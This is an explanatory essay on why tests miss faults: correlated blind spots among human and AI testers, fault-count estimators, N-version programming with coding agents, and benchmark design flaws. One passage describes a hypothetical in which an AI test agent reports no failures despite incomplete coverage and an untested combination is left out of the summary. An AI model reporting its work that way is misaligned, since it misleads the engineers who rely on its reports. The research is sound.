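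Practitioners describe a pattern similar to the one in the early experiments. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, surveyed 60 practitioners, and 58% estimated that negative tests made up less than a quarter of their test suites. Another 28% estimated more, and the rest didn't know. Less experienced people tended to report fewer negative tests. Such estimates can be far off. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* cites a study that monitored 416 developers for about five months and found that they spent a quarter of their time testing, though they thought they spent half.

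Most of the experiments used students, who may be a reasonable substitute for professionals in short exercises. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the same researchers had students search a program for planted defects. When they repeated it with professional developers, the results did not differ significantly. This does not show how well students represent people who have worked on the same product for years.

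Experience may help more with the earlier step of deciding what to vary. In *Contributions of tester experience and a checklist guideline* (2010), Poon, Tse and colleagues gave 16 practitioners parts of three commercial specifications, for sales on credit, credit-card purchases and airline meal planning. The practitioners had worked in software for an average of 11.9 years. They had to list the "categories" that affect what each system does, such as a card's credit limit, and divide each category into groups of values. Any category they left out would go untested, as the number of requests did in the refund suite.

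Poon and colleagues compared the practitioners with 92 students from an earlier study. For the most complex specification, the airline meals, students omitted an average of 3.6 relevant categories each, and practitioners omitted 1.4. For the simplest, credit sales, the practitioners did worse. Eight of them omitted five categories in total, while 48 students omitted one between them. With so few practitioners, the difference could be chance, or they may have taken less care over a task that looked easy.

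In the categories they did list, practitioners' most common mistake was to group values that the system treats differently. For example, a tester might group gold and diamond cards even though their credit limits differ, then try only a gold card and miss a fault that affects only diamond cards.

The researchers next discussed the mistakes with the practitioners, gave them a checklist and had them work on specifications they hadn't seen. The number of omitted categories fell from 21 to 7. The checklist may not explain the whole drop, because the practitioners had also practised the method and heard about their errors. One of the researchers, who knew what the study was meant to show, judged the answers.

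### Gaps in real and graded test suites

Test suites can leave gaps even when they run nearly all the code. *How do students test software units?* (2021) describes a course in which students' tests covered an average of 95.4% of the branches (alternative paths through the code) in their programs. The teacher then ran all the students' tests on all their programs, and together the tests found only 13.6% of the known bugs. Almost all students had tested only the default scenario. But their grades depended on branch coverage, so they had little reason to test anything else.

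Professional test suites also have gaps. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) used a tool to compare the behaviour of methods in well-tested software projects with what the developers' tests check, and estimated that 17.5% of the behaviours went untested. The most common gaps were exceptions, such as the error a method should raise when it receives no data, and side effects, such as changes to stored data that don't appear in the method's answer. The refund flaw resembles an untested side effect, because each payment changes how much the customer may still receive.

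Developers do test some unusual cases. The 13 professionals in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* also wrote tests for boundary values and errors, which the paper calls "bad weather tests". They could see the code, whereas the Oulu students had only a specification, and code can suggest cases that a specification leaves out. For instance, a line that raises an error can prompt a developer to test that error.

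### Tests written with AI help

Many developers now write tests with the help of language models. Ramler and colleagues gave 30 students an hour to find defects in a Java library with any AI tools they liked, and compared them with 48 students who had worked by hand in an experiment published in 2012. On average, the students with AI wrote 59 tests and found 6.5 defects, compared with 27 tests and 3.7 defects for those who worked by hand. They also produced more false alarms, 5.1 compared with 2.7.

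This works out at about 11 defects per hundred tests with AI and 14 without, so the improvement came from the larger number of tests. Some decline in defects per test is expected, because testers find the easiest defects first. The two groups also took part more than a decade apart, and students with poor results could withhold them in the newer experiment, so AI may not explain the whole difference. The researchers didn't record how many tests went beyond the documentation.

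In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) had 18 students test two small Java programs. Some used a general AI assistant, while others used TestCompass, a tutor that describes missing tests but doesn't write them. The students with the general assistant produced more tests, but the two groups' tests were similar on most measures of quality. On one of the two programs, the TestCompass group covered about as many requirements with significantly fewer tests.

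TestCompass looks for lines of code that no test has run, so it probably would not have led the refund developers to their flaw.

AI agents may test more of the standard edge cases than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) searched about 180,000 test files from agents and about 25,000 from people for five kinds of edge case: a missing value, an empty list or dictionary, an empty string, zero and minus one. Each agent file contained 0.62 of these on average, compared with 0.32 for files from people.

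The search counted only values written directly into a test's function calls, so it missed any that were first stored in a variable. It also couldn't detect minus one, because Python's parser represents it as a minus sign applied to the number one. It looked for only five kinds of value, so a test that requests two refunds of $60 would have scored zero. All five are textbook cases that will have appeared often in a model's training data.

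Students in *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) complained that ChatGPT's tests often missed edge cases. Some also felt less responsible for tests they hadn't written and were more willing to accept them unchecked. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Zhou, Saghi and colleagues watched 14 developers work on their own projects and judged that 53.7% of the actions involving a language model showed some bias, significantly more than for other actions. Their study covered programming in general, and the figure depends on how the researchers classified each action.

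A language model used to design tests may also favour the specification. In *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025) examined ChatGPT-4.0 for confirmation bias in designing tests and proposed a system of several AI agents to reduce it. If a developer accepts a model's tests without asking what they leave out, the tests will reflect any bias in the model instead of the developer's own.

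Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, imagines how AI-assisted testing of an industrial control system could go wrong. One agent directs another to check how the system's inputs interact. The second reports no failures but has covered only single interactions. A third detects that an important combination remains untested, but the engineer's summary omits this.

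## Why more testers with the same beliefs find little more

A team worried about gaps in its tests can add testers, either people or extra copies of a language model. How much the new testers help depends on which faults they miss. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how much a second tester should add and why this is usually less than people expect.

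### Why a second tester misses the same faults

In their model, each fault i has its own miss probability, θ(i), the chance that one application of a testing procedure fails to find it. One application might be an afternoon of testing by a developer on the refund team. A second would be an afternoon of testing by a colleague with the same training and ideas about what could go wrong.

Suppose a program contains 100 faults, 50 of kinds the developers expect and 50 of kinds they don't. Each developer has a 10% chance of missing any given expected fault and a 90% chance of missing any given unexpected one. On average, one developer misses 5 expected faults and 45 unexpected ones, or 50 in all.

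It is tempting to think that a second developer will find half of what the first one missed and leave 25. That would be true if every fault had a miss probability of 0.5. But the chance that both developers miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the expected faults and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the others, so the number they both miss is

50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 41

The second developer finds only nine new faults. Of the 50 faults that the first developer missed, 45 are of the unexpected kind, and the second developer nearly always misses those too.

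For any set of faults, the chance that two runs of one procedure both miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction that assumes independence, here 0.5² = 0.25. The variance measures how much the miss probability differs from fault to fault. In the example, every θ is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16 and the total is 0.41. A variance is never negative, so two runs of the same procedure can't do better than independence predicts. They do worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others, even if the two developers never speak to each other.

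Adding more developers of the same kind closes the gap slowly:

| Developers | Faults that all of them miss | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 41 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.0001 |

If the miss probability for the unexpected faults were 1, as it was for the refund flaw, instead of 0.9, all 50 would remain no matter how many developers joined.

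A fault may have a high miss probability because nobody expects it or because it appears on only one input in a million. Only the first cause is a blind spot, but the model doesn't include the cause, and both raise the variance.

### Testers with different strengths

If the second tester uses a different procedure, B, the chance that A and B both miss a random fault is

E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

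The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose B has exactly the opposite strengths to the developers in the example. B alone also misses 50 faults, but the chance that A and B both miss any given fault is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so together they miss only nine. It would take 17 developers like A to miss fewer than nine.

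Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if two runs of procedure A leave as many faults as two runs of procedure B, one run of each leaves fewer, unless A and B have identical miss probabilities for every fault. This holds even when those probabilities are positively correlated, so two procedures don't need opposite strengths to be worth combining.

They illustrate the model with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check programs by reading the code and half to run tests. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers examined two simulated signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program, taken from those they had seen at signalling contractors. The two groups struggled with different faults. Only 15% of checkers but 94% of testers missed one fault,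 while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another.

From these proportions, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that various pairs would leave undetected:

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| Mixed pair, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

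The mixed pair does best on both programs, although testers alone did slightly worse than checkers alone. If two checkers missed faults independently of each other, 18% of faults would remain, well below the 24.4% in the table. The students didn't work in pairs, and 16 planted faults are a small sample. The two groups differed in method as well as in what they expected, so the data are stronger evidence for combining methods than for combining beliefs.

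A team can't measure miss probabilities for faults it hasn't found, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest sorting known faults into classes and recording how often each procedure misses each class. In the railway data, checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved a particular way of labelling train routes, and testers missed 29%. Checkers missed 33% of the other faults, and testers missed 55%. A manager with such records could choose a second tester who is better at finding the classes of fault the first one often misses, and could recruit a red team the same way. The records wouldn't cover a class in which nobody has yet found a fault. A newcomer with different ideas will also add little if they find very few faults.

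### Counting the faults that remain

Shared beliefs also distort estimates of how many faults are left. One way to estimate this number is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch a batch, mark and release it, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

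With two testers, the faults that the first one found play the part of the marked fish. The estimated total is the first tester's finds multiplied by the second's and divided by the overlap. In the example with 100 faults, each developer finds 50. The chance that both find a fault is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the expected faults and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the others, which gives an overlap of 41. The estimate is

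50 × 50 ÷ 41 ≈ 61

Together the developers have found 59 different faults and missed 41, but they would conclude that only about two remain. The method assumes that a fault the first developer found is no more likely than any other to be on the second developer's list. Here, 82% of the second list was already on the first because both developers looked in the same places.

The estimate is too high instead if the testers have opposite strengths. Their lists then share only nine faults, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 9, or about 278, although there are only 100 faults and the testers have already found 91. A manager who sees only the two lists can't tell whether the testers agree because few faults are left or because they think alike.

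### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen so far. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 test conversations reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about 1.2%. The reasoning is that when many kinds have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up yet.

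Unlike capture–recapture, this method allows some failures to be much rarer than others. But it estimates a probability rather than the number of faults, so there could be a hundred undiscovered failures even when the estimate is tiny.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs, often by making random changes to existing files. Böhme treated each path that an input takes through the code as a species. In one trial, a fuzzer ran for a week on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was

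447 ÷ 63,600,000 ≈ 0.000007

After 24 hours the estimate was about a ninth of that, and no input had crashed the library. Because Böhme counted any crash as a new species, the same figure was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause the first crash.

Estimates of the total number of species were less steady. Böhme used a formula that takes the number of species seen and adds a correction based on how many were seen once and how many twice. After 12 hours it implied a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week it gave 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392.

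*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate. With 95% confidence, the error is at most about 16 percentage points after 1,000 observations and half a point after a million. For Böhme's 63.6 million inputs, the bound is some 90 times as large as the estimate itself. The estimate may be much more accurate in practice, but the bound is too loose to rule out rare failures.

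More seriously, the estimate covers only the kind of inputs the tester drew. Böhme notes that every statistical claim holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Every test in the refund suite passed, so the Good–Turing estimate would have been zero, which is correct for customers who make one request but not for those who ask twice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, state that reliability estimates in general require tests that are statistically representative of the cases in real use.

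Researchers have recently adapted the method to AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it from situations that never appeared in the data to those that appeared too seldom to support a reliable judgement. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address when to stop testing. An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if developers fix the number of tests in advance. If they check the limit after every test and stop when it looks good, it may look good only by chance. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it.

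The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions of people using coding agents. A language model identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. At the start, a randomly drawn session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%.

These figures depend on what counts as a failure and what counts as a new kind. Li and colleagues automatically treated sessions with high success scores as free of failures, so they did not count any failures that the scoring model had missed in those sessions. Broader categories would also have made new kinds appear rarer. The method does not weight failures by harm, so a trivial failure counts as much as a disastrous one.

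Li and colleagues' method can correct for test users who behave differently from real customers, but only if the developers know how much more common each task is in one group than in the other. The tests must also include every task customers will bring, however rarely, because the method can't correct for a task that no tester tries, such as asking for a second refund.

### Programs written separately fail together

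Littlewood and colleagues adapted their mathematics from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, because two will then seldom be wrong at once. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

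Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to examine radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a trusted version.

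Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of such inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The students also gave similar answers when asked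 which parts of the task were hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had rejected independence of failures only for this one problem, and it did not conclude that having several versions is useless.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were run on the million inputs, where 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

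Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap. The researchers could compare 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs wrongly reported that the points didn't fit.

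Ron and colleagues trace another group of failures to an ambiguous rule about angles. A program could compare an angle directly or compare its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required a rounded comparison, and with rounding their results sometimes differed. Students in the original experiment had a similar problem when they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Knight and Leveson blamed that on a poor grasp of numerical analysis and thought none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. Whichever explanation is right, a difficult passage in a specification can lead people or models to make the same error even if they have never communicated.

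Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Discarding it would have cut the single-program average to about 173.

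The worst groups still failed 419 times. If two of the three members make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right. None of the programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, failed after passing the 200 tests, so for this problem choosing a good agent would have prevented more failures than voting.

### Shared errors in language models

The 2026 experiment used a single specification, so its shared mistakes might reflect one awkward piece of geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) instead used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 mostly smaller or older models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 71.78% did.

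Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that majority voting would bring if failures were independent. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to about a quarter. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The best pair of models together reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the best single model.

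Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged. A team that counts different-looking failures could therefore overestimate how varied its testers are.

Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models overlapped less with others. The two studies measured different things, since a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87%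 of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

This affects testers who use models as oracles. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of nine models is worth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

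9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model in the group is wrong, as Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Across 67 models, this happened on 5.2% of questions, while a statistical model that already allowed for correlation predicted 2.3%. Chen concludes that improvement comes from models that fail on different questions, not from having more models.

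Choosing models from different companies may not be enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This has the same form as the result for two testing procedures, since the second term is a covariance. An experiment with 15 models used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The error rates of the individual models mattered at least as much as the differences between the models,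 so replacing an accurate judge with a less accurate one from another family could make a panel worse.

### From shared mistakes to missed tests

Most of this evidence concerns writing programs or answering questions, so it bears only indirectly on how people choose tests. In both missile-defence experiments the million inputs were random, so nobody's beliefs determined which cases were tried. Making a mistake is also different from failing to test for it. A programmer who calculates the wrong circle might still try a long, flat triangle and notice that the answer looks odd, while another might write correct code without thinking to test that case.

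The same mistaken belief could easily lead a programmer both to write a fault and to miss it in testing. A student who forgets that an angle of 180 degrees makes a straight line has no reason to test that angle. The students did test their own programs, and the shared faults survived, but Knight and Leveson did not analyse those tests. To measure the effect directly, researchers need to count the faults that several testers find separately and together. They have begun to do this with language models that write general rules for checking code.

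The evidence applies directly when testers use agreement between programs as their oracle. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument of the time that engineers could run two versions on many inputs and accept every answer the versions agreed on, without having to work out the right answers. If both versions calculate the wrong circle, they agree and the test passes. A panel of model judges fails in the same way when the judges share an error.

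Random inputs can expose some shared mistakes because nobody has to suspect the mistake first. In the 2026 experiment, the circle mistake caused shared failures on about 419 of the million inputs. A program that fails that often has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which explains how so many got through. Its chance of passing 10,000 is only about 1.5%. The testers would still need an oracle that calculates the right circle.

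## How AI benchmarks inherit their authors' assumptions

Developers often test their models on public benchmarks. The people who write these benchmarks have their own expectations about how models will fail, so their questions can have blind spots too. When many developers rely on the same benchmark, they can all miss the failures it leaves out.

Suppose the shop in the refund example publishes a benchmark for refund assistants. Each choice its authors make can exclude some failures before anyone runs a test.

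| Step | The authors' choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Construct (what to measure) | Resistance to manipulation | Overpayments to honest customers |
| Categories | Anger, false authority, foreign languages | Repeated requests |
| Instructions to question writers | "Write one message from a customer" | Failures that take two messages |
| Examples | Three angry messages | Many of the calm ones |
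| Items (the questions themselves) | Ten people write 1,000 messages | Pretexts that none of the ten think of |
| Filtering | Keep messages that fooled last year's model | Faults that only newer models have |
| Scoring | Pass if no single payment exceeds $100 | Two payments of $60 |

### Deciding what to measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people, so a model can do well on one harmlessness benchmark and still behave in ways another team would call harmful.

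Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 43% included questions that their authors wrote by hand, and almost as many reused material from older benchmarks. Reused questions carry over choices made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its authors pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% took some.

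When two experts classified the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately. Its sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. The review also describes how authors built their benchmarks but does not measure how many failures they missed as a result.

### Question writers copy the examples

Many language benchmarks of the late 2010s consisted of questions written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each benchmark's authors gave them instructions with a few sample questions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the samples for 14 benchmarks with the questions the crowdworkers wrote. On average, 73% of a benchmark's samples shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the crowdworkers' questions had the same pattern. In a set of questions about how long events last, all three samples began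 with "how long", as did 88% of the test questions.

Parmar and colleagues tested whether people simply find "how long" the natural way to ask about duration. They asked graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without the samples. The students used "how long" in 38% of their duration questions without samples and 68% with them. In the other task, "what is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The students also used ten different patterns for duration without samples but only four with them. The percentages are rough because there were only ten participants, but the increase appeared in both tasks. The 13 professional developers did something similar when they derived each new test input from their last one.

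Copied patterns can also inflate scores. A small language model, trained on each benchmark's full training data, averaged 56.4 out of 100 on test questions with the dominant pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For a larger model, the gap was only 1.4 points. These gaps may be poor evidence about today's scores, because both models are far weaker than current ones and developers no longer usually train a separate model for each benchmark. But the effect on the question writers doesn't depend on the model. Showing new testers a few sample tests may narrow what they try, although Parmar and colleagues did not study software testers.

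Individual writers have habits too. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three benchmarks with a known writer for each question. In OpenBookQA, an elementary science benchmark, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. A model could often recognise the most productive writers from their questions alone.

If a model learns writers' habits in training, it may do worse on questions by other writers. Geva and colleagues trained a model on OpenBookQA, leaving out the questions written by five minor contributors, then tested it on those questions. They did this for five such groups, and each time accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size.

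To check whether the new writers had just written harder questions, the researchers ran a test for each of the five most productive writers in each benchmark. They moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions from the test set to the training data. If the questions were just harder, training on a few should not have helped much with the others. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and a second benchmark, CommonsenseQA. It barely changed in the third, MNLI, whose roughly 400,000 examples are spread more evenly among 380 writers, which may have made individual habits matter less.

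These experiments show that thousands of questions can vary much less than one would expect from their number. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. However, the experiments measured style, and a team with a recognisable style could still think of every important failure.

### Scoring rules can hide failures

In 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, at least part of the score depended on an exact match with a stored answer. This kind of scoring is easy to run and repeat, but a model can lose points for a correct answer written in the wrong form. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce.

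Small changes in a question's formatting can also change the score. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, changing the labels from (A) to (1) or adding a space before the answer could change accuracy by about 5%. A difference of that size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

A scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic ran a social bias benchmark that scores answers from −1 (strongly anti-stereotyped) to 1 (strongly stereotyped), with 0 meaning no bias. Some models scored 0, and the team thought it had made progress. Then one of the benchmark's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. Useless answers got the same score as unbiased ones, and the team found the problem only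 because a colleague suspected it.

### A grid of things to test

Authors can try to compensate for gaps in their imagination with a list of things to consider. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built such a list into CheckList, a method for testing language models. It is a grid whose rows are ten general abilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

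- In a minimum functionality test, the model answers simple questions with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as a complaint.
- In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- In a directional test, the tester makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message about an airline should not make its tone more positive.

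The last two types are metamorphic relations, rules about how a known change in the input should affect the output. They let testers use messages that nobody has labeled with the right answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The systems failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

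The researchers then measured how much the method helps other people. They gave 18 participants with a background in language technology two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six had no extra help, six received descriptions of the abilities, and six received both the descriptions and templates that produce many examples from one sentence. To keep the sessions short, participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

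| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests that exposed a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list alone. People who had it wrote more tests, and about 54% of those tests found a bug, compared with 38% for people without help. The unaided group had the same two hours as everyone else, so they apparently missed the other abilities because they didn't think of them or didn't expect them to matter. The groups were small and the participants rated the bugs themselves, though a new rater got nearly identical results.

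The list directs people to abilities its authors already considered important. All ten rows concern language or reasoning about a text, so the refund developers could have filled in the whole grid without trying a second request. But people can add to the list. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial systems, which had already gone through many rounds of testing and repair. The team found bugs it hadn't known about and suggested abilities missing from the grid, such as coping with texts of different lengths. Nobody measured what the team would have found in five hours without the grid.

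### Paying people to find failures

Another approach is to let the system's own mistakes determine which cases go into the test. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, tried this in 2011 with programs that helped advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Hate speech appeared on fewer than one page in 1,000. If a program correctly classifies 95% of such pages, a person checking pages at random would have to read about

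1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000

to find one that it missed.

Companies usually save effort by checking the pages the model is least sure about. Attenberg and colleagues were more worried about "unknown unknowns", which Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* defines as cases where a model is confident but wrong. They paid crowdworkers up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the model, with the most money going to its most confident mistakes.

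In the first versions of the game, players could earn money for any mistake the program made, so they sent in harmless pages it had flagged as hate speech, which were easier to find. The researchers wanted hate speech that the program had missed, and had to make finding it a separate task. Even though players could search freely, the researchers had to decide in advance which kind of failure was worth paying for.

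In the final version, 27% of the pages that players submitted fooled the hate-speech program. Workers found errors in 9% of a sample that included pages from every level of confidence. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The program had been completely confident when it made about a quarter of the errors that players found. The company's developers didn't have to predict these errors, though the players still relied on their own ideas of what might fool a machine.

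Researchers later used similar methods to build benchmarks. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) describes a 2017 contest in which some teams built language systems and others wrote examples to break them. In adversarial data collection, as the method became known, people try to write questions that a model will get wrong, with the model answering as they write.

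Benchmark authors also have a practical reason to select questions this way, because many ordinary questions are too easy for models. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) includes a group of 29 recall questions with an average score of 99%. The researchers classed 90% of them as trivial. Such questions can confirm that a model knows school science but can't show which of two good models is better.

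### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used selection by failure to find easy questions that strong models get wrong. The Google team collected widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI systems and sorted them by the ability involved. They then wrote new questions and kept only those on which at least one of five models made a mistake in four tries. They also wrote variants of each question with different names, wording or picture details, and each variant had to make at least one model fail.

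One benchmark includes only failures with "Shock Value", meaning that they look absurd for such a capable model. This favours unexpected failures, which most test suites lack. But it leaves out dull ones, such as an AI shop assistant overpaying by $20, which would probably not shock anyone.

The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, or 16 answers in a row. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

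C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the four results, so one mistake in 24 answers cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If each answer independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual scores are higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

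A tester who tries only one version of a question could easily miss these failures. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake, the model failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. Testing one version at random from such a family would miss the failure three times out of four. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

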